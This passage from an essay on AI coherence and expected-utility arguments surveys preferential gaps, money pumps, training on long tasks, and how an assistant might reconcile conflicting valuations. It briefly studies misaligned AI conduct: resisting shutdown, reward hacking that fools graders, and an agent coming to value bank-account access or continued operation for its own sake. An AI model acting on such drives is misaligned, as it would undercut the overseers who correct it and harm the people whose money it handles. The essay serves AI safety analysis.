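Thornley rejects the argument's first step because none of the theorems cited for it proves it. In the best-known theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. It also concerns preferences at a single time, so an agent could satisfy all four axioms with one goal in the morning and another in the afternoon. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

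Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires an agent faced with any two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent. In Thornley's counterexample, a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. But she might still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, although she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

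A trader might try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She has no preference against this, so she may accept. He then offers the egg alone for the album. If she accepts again, she is back to the egg but has lost the dollar. Her preferences never required her to accept, though. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. She has turned down the egg with a dollar, which is better than the egg alone, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, the policy protects her from every money pump of this kind without making her act against any preference.

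The policy requires the agent to remember past offers. The assistant could make the first trade in a memo session and the second in a chat session without knowing what it had turned down. Thornley's defense therefore works better for an agent with a continuous record than for one whose sessions are separate.

Other writers dispute how much the gaps matter. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump against them succeeds as a prediction about how AI systems will behave. He still rejects the coherence argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump for violations of another axiom, continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, however tiny, which is strange but doesn't guarantee a loss.

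Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with gaps have a reason to close them. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. The table shows how much each values three toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and John vetoes the swap. If they start with anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni, and David vetoes it. John gets 1.5 on average and David gets 2. If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. Their agreement gives the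 pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such agreements may fail if the parties expect different offers. In their example, the friends also plan ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future when they trade. This combination could be realistic if a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.

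In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but do not resist shutdown. Whether these gaps in their preferences last therefore matters for safety. Thorstad describes small coin-collecting agents, trained by Cullen and colleagues, that have gaps of this kind between short and long runs, so training can create gaps as well as close them. But these agents had no way to rewrite their own preferences, so the experiment does not test whether a more capable agent would close the gaps itself.

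In a discussion of his essay, Thornley accepted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something very close to a utility maximizer. But he denies that the theorems give an agent that doesn't start out as a utility maximizer much reason to become one.

### Rewards for long tasks

In training, developers reward systems for completing projects, and frontier models can now complete tasks that take a person about a week. An agent that kept undoing its own work would rarely succeed, so this training should reduce inconsistency within a project.

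Training has less effect on inconsistency between projects. Suppose developers grade the assistant on 1,000 budgets prepared as memos and 1,000 prepared in chats, and the graders consider buying the £2,000 course and declining it equally reasonable. The assistant can buy it in every memo, decline it in every chat and still get full marks. If a single project included both a memo and a chat, the assistant might order the course, cancel it and lose a £200 deposit. That would lower its score, so training would push it to be consistent. Longer projects tend to involve more documents and conversations, so training should remove more context dependence as tasks get longer. It would still leave contradictions that appear only when someone compares separate projects.

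Training can also reward context dependence. If graders prefer confident memos and cautious chats, a model may learn to give a higher value for the same thing in memos than in chats. Bales notes that a system may approximate a utility maximizer mainly in environments like those it was trained in.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is similarly uneven. In the trading simulation, newer models kept to their goals under pressure that made GPT-4o-mini drift. But models' detailed preference rankings did not become steadily more consistent with size, and Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Even when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks only to reproduce the steps of an optimizer, increasing the networks' size reduced their systematic errors faster than their inconsistency. These studies compare finished models, which differ in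 many ways, so they do not isolate the effect of rewarding long tasks.

### How rare optimizers are

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that coherence will be hard to train. They claim that optimizers have "measure zero" among dynamical systems. A dynamical system moves from one state to another according to a rule, which may include some randomness. A language model is one because each token it writes changes the text it reads next. "Measure zero" means that a dynamical system picked at random has no chance of being an optimizer, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. Hägele and colleagues add that more capable models have more possible states and actions, which makes them harder to constrain.

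Hägele and colleagues give a further reason in their blog post: the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, a system with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states, and it would have to make progress from each.

A dangerous system need not be an exact optimizer, so "measure zero" overstates the difficulty. But even rough optimizers could be extremely rare among systems picked at random. A random number between 0 and 1 has a 2% chance of being within 0.01 of 0.5, but the chance that 20 independent random numbers are all that close is about 1 in 10³⁴.

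Developers do not pick systems at random, however. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes Claude Opus 4.5's point that training produces grammatical English, which is just as rare. A simple rule can also satisfy a huge number of constraints. For example, on a smooth, bowl-shaped surface with any number of dimensions, a walker who keeps taking small enough steps downhill will make progress from every starting point.

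In his critique, RobertM accepts that coherent optimizers may not arise without considerable effort. He replies that AI companies are making that effort, because they want systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that Claude was right and that this was his point. He said that nearly every interesting property is rare and that developers almost always have to work hard to get it. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes their training rewards, and wants to know what their remaining failures will look like. He argues that companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance.

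His answer makes the rarity argument much less informative, because if useful abilities are all equally rare, we cannot use rarity to predict which of them developers will achieve. His point about total error is stronger, but pressure to reduce total error may still affect the mix of consistent and random errors. Small errors in the same direction add up over a long task, while random ones partly cancel, so a grader who checks the final result will often penalize consistent errors more. Training on long tasks might then leave mostly random errors. The exception would be reward hacking, because the grader would mistake it for success.

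### Competition between systems

Developers keep and improve the systems that perform best, and customers choose among them. Grace expects this competition to favor coherent agents. But competition selects for overall performance, so an inconsistent system can win if it is good enough at other things.

Bales gives company boards as an example. Suppose three directors vote on three plans:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
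|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board can have circular preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. Many boards in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either circular preferences seldom do serious damage or the benefits of voting outweigh the damage.

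Money pumps are also an awkward way to exploit someone, which may help explain why researchers have found so few victims. The exploiter has to know the victim's preferences and be able to supply the goods. Lying and threats are often easier, and they work on coherent agents too. A company might therefore protect its AI system better by teaching it to recognize fraud than by removing every cycle from its preferences.

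AI systems may be easier to exploit than people in some ways. Bales mentions that an adversary might get access to a system's code. Many customers also use copies of the same model, so if one discovers that a shop's assistant gives larger refunds for complaints written in verse, thousands of others can use the trick the next day. The shop would soon demand a fix, but only for that inconsistency.

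Commercial competition has not removed context dependence so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the idea that competition selects for coherence, since few customers would notice or care that a model ranks two hypothetical rescues differently in an essay and a video script. Competition may have removed other inconsistencies that customers did notice.

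### Reflection and the cost of repair

A system that examined its own preferences could find contradictions that no grader or customer noticed. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit and talk, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a system that notices a conflict in its preferences, cares about it and can change itself may start to behave differently.

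Current models can do some of this within a conversation. Filbry and colleagues found that some reasoning models gave far more consistent probabilities when they could see their earlier answers. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in most models Hägele and colleagues tested. But reasoning made GLM-4.5's preferences less orderly. None of these experiments let a model review its values across many contexts and keep the result.

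If the assistant can't carry its conclusions from one session to another, reflection might only make each session more consistent within itself. The assistant could think carefully in a memo session and settle on £3,000, then think just as carefully in a chat session and settle on £1,200. To reconcile the two figures, it would need notes that both sessions read or some influence over its own training. John and David, by contrast, could make their agreement because they could talk to each other.

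Repair also takes effort. An assistant that compares 1,000 possible purchases has about 500,000 pairs to judge and 166 million sets of three to check for circular preferences. Bales notes that maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail, although the agent may be able to approximate it. The agent could also spend that effort on something else, such as learning more about finance.

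A capable agent may therefore repair only the contradictions that are worth repairing. Suppose resolving a contradiction takes £20 of computing and each occurrence costs the charity £5. The repair takes four years to pay for itself if the contradiction occurs once a year, but prevents £260 of losses in the first year if it occurs every week. For this reason, Bales expects AI systems to become more coherent mainly in situations they are likely to encounter, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

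An agent may even have a reason to keep contradictory preferences. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor. Bales points out that a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will give up resources to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so this trade would make things worse by the original system's standards.

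### What a reconciled goal might look like

Grace guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will resemble its old self, but with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about 12. It is unlikely to lose interest in balls and adopt an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. By the same reasoning, the assistant would probably settle on a value for the course somewhere between £1,200 and £3,000.

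The exact value could depend on the assistant's history. Suppose it averages its valuations over all its sessions. If 80 percent of them were memos, it settles on £2,640 and buys the course at £2,000. If only 20 percent were memos, it settles on £1,560 and declines. Copies of the same model could therefore reach different goals at two charities that use memos at different rates. The assistant might instead decide that one of the valuations was a mistake, or that the two settings call for different answers.

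Averaging would favor values that many contexts share. At a price of £2,000, buying the course gains £1,000 by the memo valuation and loses £800 by the chat valuation, an average gain of £100. If training has also taught the assistant to value access to the charity's bank account for its own sake, at £500 in both settings, that value would still be £500 after averaging. The reconciled assistant would therefore care more about access than about the decision on the course, even though the decision mattered more in each setting.

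This would be dangerous if the shared value were control over money or continued operation. But a value such as honesty or willingness to accept correction would have the same advantage if developers had managed to teach it in every context.
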